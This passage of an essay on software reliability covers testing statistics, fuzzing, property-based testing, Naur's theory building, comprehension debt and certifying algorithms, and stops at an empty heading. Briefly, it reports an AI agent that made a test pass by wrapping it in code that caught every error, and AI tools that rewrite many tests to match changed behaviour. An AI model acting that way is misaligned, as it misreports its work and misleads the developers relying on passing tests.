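A tester who takes Popper's advice will choose inputs on which the program seems likely to fail. Frankl and colleagues call this debug testing. Testers typically try the largest and smallest values allowed, or make sure every line of code runs at least once. In operational testing, the tester instead draws inputs from the operational profile and waits for failures.

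Debug testing can improve a program much faster than operational testing. Suppose that a program fails only on one group of related inputs, which has a total probability of 0.001 in use, and that each test by a skilled tester has a probability of 0.01 of hitting this group. Once a test exposes the failure, a programmer fixes the program for the whole group. After 300 debug tests, the chance that the program still fails on the group is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the expected failure rate has fallen from 0.001 to about 0.00005. After 300 operational tests, the chance is still 74 per cent, and the expected failure rate is 0.00074.

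But if all 300 debug tests pass, the tester can conclude only that tests chosen this way fail less than about one time in a hundred. To turn this into a failure rate for ordinary use, the tester would need to know how much more likely debug tests are to hit a failure than ordinary use is. That depends on where the undiscovered failures are. If the tester's instincts are bad, the program may even fail more often in use than under test.

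Finding many failures doesn't guarantee much progress either. Suppose a program has two groups of failures. The first has a probability of one in ten million in use, but debug tests hit it one time in ten. The second has a probability of one in a thousand in use, but debug tests hit it only one time in ten thousand. A hundred debug tests will almost certainly expose the first group but have only about a 1 per cent chance of exposing the second. If the programmers repair only the first, the failure rate in use will hardly change.

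Frankl and colleagues find that neither debug testing nor operational testing is always better. In their simplest model, debug testing gives the more reliable program if it triggers failures more often for the same money. They report that only a small minority of companies used operational testing, and that case studies had not settled whether the majority was right not to. A company can do both, first looking for faults and then measuring the finished program's failure rate with fresh random tests.

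### Fuzzing as the discovery of species

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. If it has found none after a day, somebody has to decide whether to continue. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes a method for this decision from ecology. An ecologist who has caught a thousand insects in a forest may want to know the probability that the next one belongs to a species not yet caught. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is some aspect of what the program does with it, such as which path the program takes through its code or whether it crashes.

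The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input belongs to a new species is f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species that have occurred exactly once. The reasoning is to compare each input with all the others. Its species is new relative to theirs only if no other input belongs to it, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs. For example, if the species are paths through the program, and ten inputs take path A five times, path B three times, and paths C and D once each, the estimate is 2/10.

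Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. A second tool, AddressSanitizer, made the program crash whenever it misused memory.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs so far (n) | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once (f₁) | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path (f₁/n) | about 7 in a million | about 8 in ten million |
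| Expected wait for a new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

A first crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one can't be greater than the chance that it shows a new species. The formula 1 − f₁/n estimates the probability that the next input shows nothing new. Böhme concludes that testing can show the absence of bugs with that likelihood, which goes too far because a program can contain a fault that hardly any generated input reaches.

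For crashes alone, the earlier bound of 3/n is tighter. With 124.8 million inputs and no crash, it is about 2.4 in a hundred million. The species estimate is more useful for behaviour that the oracle cannot check. A fuzzer doesn't detect when the library decodes an image into the wrong colours, but f₁/n still indicates how often its inputs would lead to new behaviour.

Both calculations treat the inputs as independent draws, but AFL makes new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new paths. This can produce sudden progress that the statistics don't predict. Ten minutes into the experiment, the tests had executed 70.5 per cent of the library's statements. Böhme's formula predicted that this would rise to 71.7 per cent in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 per cent. After a day, a related formula suggested that AFL had found about 98 per cent of the paths it could ever find,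 which implies a total of about 5,200, but by the end of the week AFL had found 5,392. In experiments on six programs, Böhme found that such estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

The estimates also apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can produce, in the proportions in which it produces them. AFL randomly alters image files, while people mostly open ordinary photographs, so f₁/n is not an estimate of θ. The method also works with other definitions of a species. For example, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if each species is a mutant that the tests can detect, the method can estimate how many mutants the tests would detect if they ran forever.

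### Testing general properties

Checking for crashes is convenient because nobody has to know the right output for millions of generated inputs. Property-based testing can also catch wrong answers. The programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that violates it. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularized the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python.

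An ordinary test of a sorting function might check that 1, 3, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. A property-based test might check, for many random lists, that no element of the result is larger than the next. That property is too weak, since a function that always returned an empty list would pass. If the output must also contain the same values as the input, a function that sorted the list but removed duplicates would still pass. The properties fully specify sorting only if each value must also occur equally often in both lists. Many useful properties are much less complete. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original, which one can test without knowing what the compressed file should look like.

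Programmers often find it hard to think of good properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an AI agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude with instructions for using Hypothesis. The agent read a module's code and documentation, looked for properties that the code was supposed to have, and wrote and ran tests for them. When a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the code or the test was wrong. If it was convinced it had found a bug, it wrote a report.

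The agent worked through 933 modules from 100 Python packages and produced 984 reports, for about 5,500 dollars. Two members of the team reviewed 50 reports from the 80 per cent that a model had rated most highly. They judged 56 per cent to be valid bugs and 32 per cent to be valid and worth reporting. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports in that group could be anywhere from about 42 to 70 per cent, and the share among all 984 may be lower. The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts; their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then had the model score every report by a stricter standard, and 18 of the 21 reports with full marks were valid.

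The team reported five bugs to the packages' maintainers, who accepted repairs for three of them. One was in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers, sometimes returned negative ones because of rounding errors. The agent tested whether the results were always positive, as they should be. Its proposed repair was wrong, so the team had to find the cause and write a better formula.

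Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent assumed that Easter is always on a Sunday and found years in which the function returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended and resulted from a difference between calendars. A property that seems obvious can therefore be wrong, and here only the maintainers could say whether the behaviour was a bug.

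A passed test can be misleading too. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, an article for Anthropic, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapping, the test failed and exposed a bug. None of these tests measures a failure rate, because Hypothesis doesn't draw its inputs from actual use of the software.

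### Why unproved software became reliable

In the 1970s, many computer scientists expected unreliable programs to severely limit the size of software. Hoare admitted in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) that this hadn't happened. The software in telephone exchanges had tens of millions of lines, and hardly any programs had been proved correct. He cited an analysis of several thousand computer-related deaths, only about ten of which were due to software errors.

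Part of Hoare's explanation is that faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. He compared them to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites, and programmers who swat the first kind can live with the second. This works because people use even general-purpose programs in very similar ways and exercise only a tiny part of what the programs can do. Early tests and users soon cover most of these patterns of use, and after the resulting repairs new patterns turn up only rarely.

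Hoare illustrated this with a rough calculation. Suppose users of a mature system still discover 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it would occur only once in 5,000 years. The system must then contain about half a million such errors. If programmers repaired all 100 every year and made no new mistakes, they would need a thousand years to remove a fifth of the total. A system can therefore be far from correct and still fail seldom enough for people to rely on it. Hoare called his division of errors into two kinds a conjecture and wanted researchers to check it against real programs.

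The findings in Python packages fit the conjecture. People have downloaded these packages billions of times, yet one contained a function that was meant to split a dictionary into pieces and instead returned the first piece over and over. The bug presumably went unfixed because few users needed the second piece.

Hoare also answered Dijkstra's remark about testing by comparing software with factory products. Engineers test a product mainly to check the process that made it, and if it fails, they look for the cause in the production line. Similarly, if a team's programs regularly pass severe tests at the first attempt, this is evidence that the team works well, and therefore about parts of its code that no test has reached. The Bayesian calculation requires this kind of evidence because its result depends on how programs of a given kind usually fail. Hoare recommended choosing the tests at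 random at the last minute, so that programmers under pressure could not adapt a program to the tests instead of the specification.

Other causes of software's reliability had little to do with testing. Experienced colleagues reviewed designs before anyone wrote code. Programmers added many checks that should never be necessary, and systems restarted themselves quickly after a failure. Programs that searched a system's data for implausible entries and reset them could lengthen the average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare still gave some credit to research on proof, because it had led to clearer programming languages and to automatic checks that a program doesn't confuse different types of data.

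Surfing Complexity's blog post *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020), which has the same title as Hoare's paper, criticizes him for mentioning the people who operate these systems only as a source of errors, although they also keep systems running when the software malfunctions. Their work may partly explain the low number of deaths.

Another essay, also called *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, looks back on Hoare's paper and describes a problem that his mosquito analogy doesn't cover. Companies release software and patch it later, and in the meantime people buy and sell ways to exploit its faults. Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them from the operational profile. An attacker who knows the right input can trigger a fault every time, even if ordinary users meet it only once in 5,000 years.

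## The case for human understanding

A proof shows that one program meets one specification, and passed tests show how one version of the code behaves under one pattern of use. But people keep changing their programs because the conditions in which they use them change. Some programmers and computer scientists therefore hold that neither a proof nor a test record can replace a person who knows why the program works. *Programming as Theory Building*, by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), is the classic statement of this view. Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own knowledge, which he called their theory of the program, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

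### Two programs and their documentation

Naur's first example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A team he calls group A had written one that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer and decided to build on group A's. Group B received the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

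Group B was highly motivated, but in several major cases its planned extensions did not use facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and it proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The members of group A spotted these cases at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure, so group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in group B's organization later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

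The second example is a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Other programmers, who ran particular installations, had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but regularly had problems that the first group solved easily.

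This evidence is weak. Naur had no controlled experiments to support his view, though he complained that people recommended programming methods without them. Group B may simply have read the documentation badly. Still, anyone who has taken over a large program from strangers will probably recognize the situation.

### How a program dies

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory in this sense if they can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why it is written that way. When asked for a change, this programmer sees how the new requirement resembles something the program already does.

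Naur thought that nobody could write this last ability down. Having Newton's theory of mechanics requires knowing that force equals mass times acceleration and also recognizing that a swinging pendulum and an orbiting planet are both cases of this law. He held that such similarities cannot be reduced to rules, any more than the similarities between faces or the tastes of wines can.

Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. On this view, a program could be dead even if it had a valid proof and had passed every test.

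Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a program's theory from the documentation alone. He thought this would rarely be necessary, since new programmers usually know something of the old theory, but even with that knowledge, rebuilding it would be costly and might produce a theory that didn't fit the code. He preferred to let the new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh. To keep a program alive, he wanted newcomers to work beside people who already have the theory, as a student learns a musical instrument under a teacher.

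### Knowing that and understanding why

Philosophers similarly distinguish knowing that something is so from understanding why. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Stephen Grimm asks what we gain when we know that an eclipse occurred and then come to understand why. A traditional answer is that we learn the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes an objection by Duncan Pritchard. If a reliable source tells you that the moon's gravity causes the tides, you know the cause, but you will probably still ask how the moon does it.

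Several philosophers distinguish understanding by what it lets a person do. Jonathan Kvanvig emphasizes grasping how pieces of information are connected. Alison Hills argues that someone who understands why a claim is true can draw new inferences from the reasons for it, while someone who has merely accepted the claim and its reasons from another person may not be able to. Grimm compares understanding to having a map of what depends on what and being able to work out how a change in one place affects the rest. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one he has never seen before.

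Someone who hears that a proof checker has accepted a program, or that the program has passed 2,995 random tests, is in much the same position as the person who has heard about the tides. They may have excellent grounds for believing the program works, but they couldn't say what would happen if somebody changed it.

If understanding is an ability, it should also be hard to pass on. You can pass on the time of the next train by telling someone, but a teacher who explains diabetes can't be sure her students will understand it as she does. This would explain group B's trouble with the compiler. But Grimm thinks understanding is sometimes easy to pass on. If you are late for a meeting and say "traffic", your colleagues understand at once, because they already know about traffic. On this view, documentation works for readers who already know most of what they need.

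Emily Sullivan questions whether understanding requires special abilities. She points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires the ability to notice when it changes. The case for human understanding can still hold, because it depends only on the weaker claim that people who understand a program can do useful things that people who just know it works cannot.

### What a person who understands can do

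One such thing is to answer "what if" questions, including questions about conditions that no test has covered. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, gives a simplified example of a program that calculates the radiation dose from a treatment machine at a given depth in water. A detector at a depth of 10 cm has measured 0.667 gray, the unit of dose, for 100 units of machine output. A physics table gives 0.0494 per centimetre as the rate at which water weakens the beam. The calculation is in essence:

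```
output = 0.667 / 100 / exp(-0.0494 * 10)
dose   = output * units * exp(-0.0494 * depth)
```

A test repeats the measurement and passes if the calculated dose is within 2 per cent of it. This detects any larger drift in the machine's output, which is what Monperrus wants the example to show. But suppose a programmer mistypes the rate as 0.494. The test measures the dose at 10 cm, where the two exponentials cancel, so the program still calculates 0.667 and the test passes. At 5 cm, the program gives about 7.9 gray instead of 0.85. Someone who understands why the test passes can tell that it would pass with any rate, and that a second measurement at another depth would catch the error.

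A mutation testing tool could also have found the gap, by altering the rate and reporting that the test still passed. But somebody would still have to know that the rate describes how water weakens the beam, and look up its value in the right table.

The second advantage is that programmers who understand a program can choose changes that fit its design. Naur observed that there are usually many correct ways to make a given change. Suppose a tax program keeps the rates for all regions in one table, and a new law gives islands a lower rate. One programmer adds a row to the table. Another adds a special case in each of the eleven places where the program calculates tax. Both versions meet the same specification and pass the same tests. When the rate for islands changes again, the first version needs one edit and the second needs eleven, any of which somebody may forget. Rerunning the proofs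 and tests can show that the program still does what it should, but not whether a change fits the design or will make the next one harder.

People who understand a program and its purpose can also notice that the specification is wrong. The maintainers of the Easter function, for example, knew that the property the AI agent had tested was wrong. A specification can also leave something out. In *Comprehension Debt*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) mentions a program in which items might turn completely transparent while the user drags them. Nobody writes a test for that, because nobody thinks of it beforehand. A user would notice it immediately without understanding any code, but a programmer who understands the code can foresee some of these surprises before users encounter them.

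### Comprehension debt

Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of debt in 1992 to describe teams that save time by shipping immature code but develop more slowly later. Osmani applies it to understanding, defining comprehension debt as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it "any human being genuinely understands". *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) credits the term to Jason Gorman, who argued that a team must eventually work to understand the code when it has to debug or modify it.

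Osmani argues that reviewing a colleague's code used to take less time than writing it, so an experienced programmer could keep up with a junior one and learn about the system in the process. With AI tools, the junior programmer can produce code faster than the senior one can review it. Because the code looks tidy and the tests pass, reviewers approve changes they don't fully understand. Messy code slows people down, so they notice a problem, but a lack of understanding may not show until something goes wrong.

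Osmani relies heavily on tests but thinks they can't close the gap. Tests for everything a program does would often be more complex than the program. An AI tool may also change how the program behaves and then update hundreds of tests to match. The tests then all pass, but someone still has to judge whether each update was right.

He objects to reviewing only the specification for a similar reason. Two engineers working from the same specification will make different decisions about errors, unusual cases and speed, and users may come to depend on the results. A specification that settled all these decisions would more or less be the program. This isn't true of every program, but the argument is convincing for software whose users discover what they want only by using it.

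Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, describes a student team on her entrepreneurship course that was building a software product quickly. By the seventh or eighth week, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. She calls this loss of a team's shared theory of its software "cognitive debt", and suggests that teams might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it is released.

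Storey acknowledges that the students' code may also have been messy, so the case doesn't separate the two causes. She told LeadDev that even clean, well-tested code can carry cognitive debt if the people who built it can no longer explain it, or if only one of them can.

### When people only think they understand

Understanding can fail like any other source of confidence. Bentley and many careful readers followed the argument for his binary search and missed the overflow. They understood the search for mathematical integers but not for the machine's fixed-size ones, so a defender might say that they didn't fully understand the program. But if every mistake counts as proof that someone didn't understand, the claim that understanding is reliable becomes true by definition.

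The better reply is that proof and testing missed the same fault, and that understanding made the first reported failure useful. A single error message shows only that a program failed on one input. People who understood the search could work out from that message which other arrays were affected and in which languages the same line was harmless.

A more serious difficulty is that people often can't tell whether they understand something. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned that a bad explanation can give someone a satisfying sense of having understood, and Henk de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets off the ground or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are badly wrong. AI may make this worse. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026)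 cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that adopting AI answers with little scrutiny raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI tool why a module works, and the tool produces a made-up explanation that happens to be right. Kvanvig allows that someone can reach understanding through this kind of luck. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a form of knowledge, which such luck would rule out, and that people can be mistaken about whether they have it. Grimm's stricter standard is more useful for someone responsible for a program, because the lucky programmer may change the module safely this time but has no reason to trust the next explanation.

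Defenders of human understanding can check whether people understand a program without relying on whether they feel they do. If understanding is the ability to say what depends on what, people can be asked to predict what a change will do, and making the change will show whether they were right. Storey regards a team member making a change and getting a very different result from the one they expected as a reliable sign of cognitive debt. This check requires running the program, so anyone who relies on understanding also needs tests.

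The case for human understanding is also weaker for large systems. Storey accepts that no single developer ever understood all of a large system, and asks only that the team share enough understanding to change it safely. But then each member has to trust colleagues about most of the system without understanding it. Defenders can reply that a developer can at least ask a colleague follow-up questions, though this is no longer possible if the colleague leaves, as in Naur's compiler case.

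### Does it have to be a person?

Monperrus gives code much of the role that Naur reserved for programmers. He adopts Popper's idea of objective knowledge, which can exist in books and libraries without anyone holding it in mind, and argues that code is an especially good medium for such knowledge because a machine can check it by running the code. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) instead argues, against Naur, that well-written prose can convey the theory of a program. Group B's experience is evidence against this, though it was only one project. A person who learns the theory from good prose still has it in their head, so this disagreement is mainly about whether the original programmers have to be there to pass it on.

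Naur's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that nobody can state a theory of a program as rules to the claim that only a person can have one. He compared the similarities a programmer sees to those between faces or between tunes, and software now learns to recognize both from examples. An AI system might acquire a theory of a program in the same way. Under Ryle's definition, it would then have to explain the program, justify it and change it well, which people can test.

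*PRAXIS* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, reports a failure that Naur would have recognized. An agent had to follow an agreement between components that appeared neither in the requirement nor in the code it could see. It confidently submitted a well-formed program that failed every test. A newly hired programmer would have lacked the same knowledge, but might have suspected that something was missing and asked. The tests caught the problem only because somebody had built the agreement into them.

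Some teams already leave much of the understanding to AI. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), participants described accepting working code before they could explain it. When a bug appeared, one of them gave it to the AI to analyse and fix, then ran the tests again. Defenders of human understanding argue that this only postpones the work of understanding the code and makes the team more dependent on the tool. The practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) didn't try to understand every generated line, but they wanted more than one person to know what future maintenance would require.

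## The case for independent checks on code nobody reads

Practitioners who give a bug to an AI tool and then rerun the tests rely on a check instead of their own understanding. The fourth view is that this can be reasonable if the check is good enough. A good check almost always rejects a wrong result, whoever or whatever produced it, so its user doesn't need to read the program, know how it works or trust its author. For some tasks, we can prove that a check is this good.

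### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, we take each row of A and each column of B, multiply their matching entries and add up the results.

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The bottom right entry of the product is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Suppose a program nobody has read returns a matrix C with 51 in that position and every other entry correct.

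The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to check C without working out the product again. We toss a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. If C is right, the two always agree. For the wrong C, there are four possibilities:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | same |
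| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | same |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | different |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | different |

The test misses the error half the time. If we repeat the test 20 times with fresh coin tosses, the chance that it misses the error every time is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

A wrong C passes the test with probability at most one half, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that isn't 0. The test misses the error only if D times r is 0 in every row, including the row that contains d. The total for that row is s + d if the coin for d's column gives a 1, and s if it gives a 0, where s depends only on the other coins. These two totals differ, so at most one of them is 0. They are equally likely however the other coins fall, so the test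 detects the error with probability at least one half.

For matrices this small, multiplying them again would be quicker. But the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications for two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, while 20 rounds of Freivalds's test take at most 60 million. The proof also works for integers that wrap round, because adding a nonzero d still changes the total. Floating-point numbers are harder to check, because rounding can make a right answer look wrong.

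### Why the bound holds for any input and any program

A record of 2,995 passed tests bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those tested, and it can't establish whether any particular answer is correct. Freivalds's test relies on random choices made by the checker rather than on random inputs, so its bound on the chance of accepting a wrong product holds for every pair of matrices, including a pair chosen by an attacker. The bound holds whether the program fails once in a trillion uses or every time, so nobody has to estimate an operational profile.

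The checker must toss the coins only after the program has returned its answer. If r were always (1, 0), a program could put anything in the second column and pass every time.

The test has a one-in-a-million chance of missing a given wrong answer, and another 20 rounds reduce that to about one in a trillion. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong also depends on how often the program is wrong. If the program is always wrong, only about one in a million of its answers will pass, but all of those will be wrong.

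This kind of checking, called result checking, also has drawbacks that a proof of the program avoids. We have to repeat the check for every answer, and when it rejects one, we have no answer at all. In an aircraft's control system, having no answer may be as bad as having a wrong one.

### When a few tests are enough

Freivalds's test belongs to a larger family of checks on polynomials, which are expressions built from numbers and variables by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Suppose a program multiplies out (x + 1)(x − 2)(x + 3) and returns x³ + 3x² − 6x − 6. A tester gets −6 from both expressions at x = 0 and −8 from both at x = 1. But at x = 2 the first gives 0 and the second gives 2, so the program is wrong.

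Two different polynomials in one variable of degree d (the highest power) can agree at no more than d points. Passing tests at four different points would therefore have proved an expansion of degree 3 correct. For larger degrees, we can draw x at random from N possible values, and two different polynomials will agree there with a probability of at most d/N.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this bound to polynomials in many variables, where the degree d is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton, who doubted that people would ever read formal proofs, published a version of it in 1978. If the degree is 1,000 and each variable has a billion possible values, one test misses a difference with a probability of at most one in a million. The test is useful for formulas that fit on a page but have billions of terms when multiplied out.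 Freivalds's test is the case with degree 1 and two possible values for each variable.

So a single random test can achieve more here than 2,995 tests of an ordinary program, because two different polynomials of low degree can't agree almost everywhere. An ordinary program that nobody has read might contain a special case for x = 12,345, which random tests would probably miss. The tester must know that both sides are polynomials and what their degrees are. The type of arithmetic also matters, because with 32-bit integers that wrap round, 2³¹ × x is 0 for every even x, although its degree is only 1. Testers usually avoid this problem by calculating with remainders after division by a large prime.

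### Using a program to check itself

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such checks. Their checker takes a program and an input and decides whether the program's output for that input is right. It may run the program on other inputs to find out. The checker should accept the output if the program is right on all inputs, and should almost certainly reject the output if it is wrong. A grant abstract on Grantome describes this as a compromise between verification, which is hard, and testing, which offers no mathematical guarantee.

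A standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Suppose a program reports that graphs G and H are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks G or H by tossing a coin, renames its points at random, and runs the program to test whether the renamed copy matches G. If G and H are different, a correct program answers yes for every copy of G and no for every copy of H. If they are the same, the copy contains no information about which one the checker picked, so the program has a one in two chance of being right in each round and about a one in a million chance of being right in 20 rounds in a row.

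### Answers that come with evidence

A program can also supply evidence for its own answers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns, with each answer, a certificate that a simple checker can use to confirm the answer is right.

For example, the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. A faulty program might return 7, which also divides both numbers. A certifying program returns 21 and the multipliers −3 and 7, which satisfy −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any common divisor of 1,071 and 462 divides the left side of this equation, and therefore 21, so none can be larger than 21. The checker only has to confirm that the equation holds and that 21 divides both numbers.

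The same idea works for much harder problems. Suppose a program has to form as many pairs as possible from twelve people, some of whom refuse to work together. It finds five pairs and claims that a sixth is impossible. As a certificate, it names four people and a separate group of three, chosen so that every allowed pair either includes one of the four or consists of two people from the group of three. Each of the four can be in only one pair, and three people can form only one pair among themselves, so there can't be more than 4 + 1 = 5 pairs. Proving that the best solution always has such a certificate is much harder, but the user doesn't need that proof.

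Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach for LEDA, their library of algorithms, after an embarrassing bug. One of its programs tested whether a graph could be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph for which the program had answered no, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but the program contained a mistake that took them some days to find. They decided that a program should justify its answers in a way users can easily check. If the new version answers no, it points to a part of the graph that nobody can draw without a crossing.

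Mehlhorn notes in slides also called *Certifying Algorithms* that one could keep the program secret and publish only the checker. McConnell and colleagues still insist that users be able to understand why a certificate proves the answer. This is a much smaller demand than Naur's, because users need to understand only a short argument that stays the same however often somebody rewrites the program.

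That argument matters because a plausible check can be wrong. Suppose a program calculates the distance from town S to every other town. A checker might confirm that S has distance 0, that no road offers a shortcut, and that every other town's distance equals some neighbour's distance plus the length of the road between them. McConnell and colleagues prove that these checks are enough if all roads have positive length. But if the road from S to U has length 1 and a road of length 0 connects U and V, a faulty program can claim that all three towns have distance 0. The checker accepts this wrong answer because U's distance equals V's plus 0, and V's equals U's plus 0.

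Proving the checker correct can guard against such mistakes. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues consider this feasible with current tools, even where verifying the original program is not.

### Code that comes with a proof

A certificate can also cover every run of a program. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, by Necula and Lee, describes how an operating system can safely run strangers' code without monitoring it. The operating system publishes a safety policy, which might allow a program to read an incoming network packet but nothing else in memory. The supplier must deliver the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, a combination called proof-carrying code. The operating system works out from the code what the proof must establish, and then checks the proof. If somebody has tampered with the code,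 the proof will normally fail this check, and if it still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee point out that proof-carrying code needs neither cryptography nor a trusted third party. A digital signature shows who supplied a program, but even honest suppliers make mistakes. The operating system needs to check the proof only once, whereas Freivalds's test has to be part of every run. But a program meant to sort packets could discard them all and still obey the policy.

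### Which tasks have cheap checks

| Task | Check |
|---|---|
| Sort a list | Confirm that the result is in order and contains each value as often as the input does |
| Find a timetable that meets every requirement | Go through the requirements |
| Show that no such timetable exists | Easy for some kinds of timetable, but nobody has a quick method for all |
| Choose the best move in a chess position | Nobody has a quick method |
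| Calculate income tax | Mostly a second calculation from the same rules |
| Design a form that people find easy to use | Watch people use it |

Confirming that a solution works is usually easier than confirming that no solution exists or that no other is better. The pairing problem is an exception. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, including ones for the problems that introductory courses usually cover.

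They also prove that every deterministic program, meaning one that doesn't use random choices, can supply certificates without becoming much slower. But their construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, so it doesn't help someone who has unread code and no proof. Mehlhorn states that some programs that use random choices and occasionally give a wrong answer have no certifying counterpart.

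The income tax example is closer to most everyday software. The rules are long, and a checker that applied them all would be about as complicated as the program. A second program can still serve as a check, but its author may misread a rule in the same way as the first program's author. This risk is greater if one AI model writes both.

### Trusting code that one has never read

Defenders of unread code also argue that everybody already depends on it. Someone who programs in Python has probably never read the interpreter or the operating system, and hardly anybody reads the machine code that a compiler produces. In *You Already Live in an Illusion. Get Over It*, Schmidt (2026) tells engineers who refuse to ship code they don't understand that they have been shipping such code throughout their careers.

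The philosopher John Hardwig defended such reliance in general in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that if you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you can rationally believe the claim, even if you couldn't follow the expert's reasons. Otherwise, he thought, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

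One objection is that somebody once understood the compiler and the libraries, while perhaps nobody has ever understood a program that an AI system wrote. Hardwig's own account supports this objection, because he held that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Ries (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Creating a New Kind of Safety Risk*, adds that people who use a library know which code they are taking on trust. Those who build a program by describing features to an AI tool come to feel that they understand it as they watch it grow, so they don't know where their understanding ends.

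One reply is that no single person needs to have all the evidence. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. No single person could have done the experiment. He concluded that either people can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows something that none of its members knows. This answers only part of the objection, because presumably somebody understood each part of the experiment.

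A better reply is that the chain of trust can end with the check. When C passes Freivalds's test, the user has evidence about C itself, not just about the competence of whoever produced it. Some people understand why the test works, and everyone else can rely on them in the way Hardwig described. Hardwig also allowed lay people to reject an expert's opinion if they suspected bias or dishonesty. But if the check is good enough, the author's motives don't matter, because a matrix product that passes is as good from a dishonest author as from an honest one.

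Without a check, the argument from dependence is weak, because it shows that people can reasonably trust code they haven't read, but not that they should trust any particular program. Many people have used compilers for years, and language standards define what compilers should do. A program that an AI system has just written has no such record of use and no standard that defines what it should do.

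Ries gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, whose founder had an AI tool write all the code and did not read any of it. A wrong database setting exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens and 35,000 email addresses to anyone on the internet. Ries thinks any competent developer would have noticed the error. An automated test that tried to read the database without logging in would also have revealed it, but somebody would have had to ask for that test.

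### Who holds this view now

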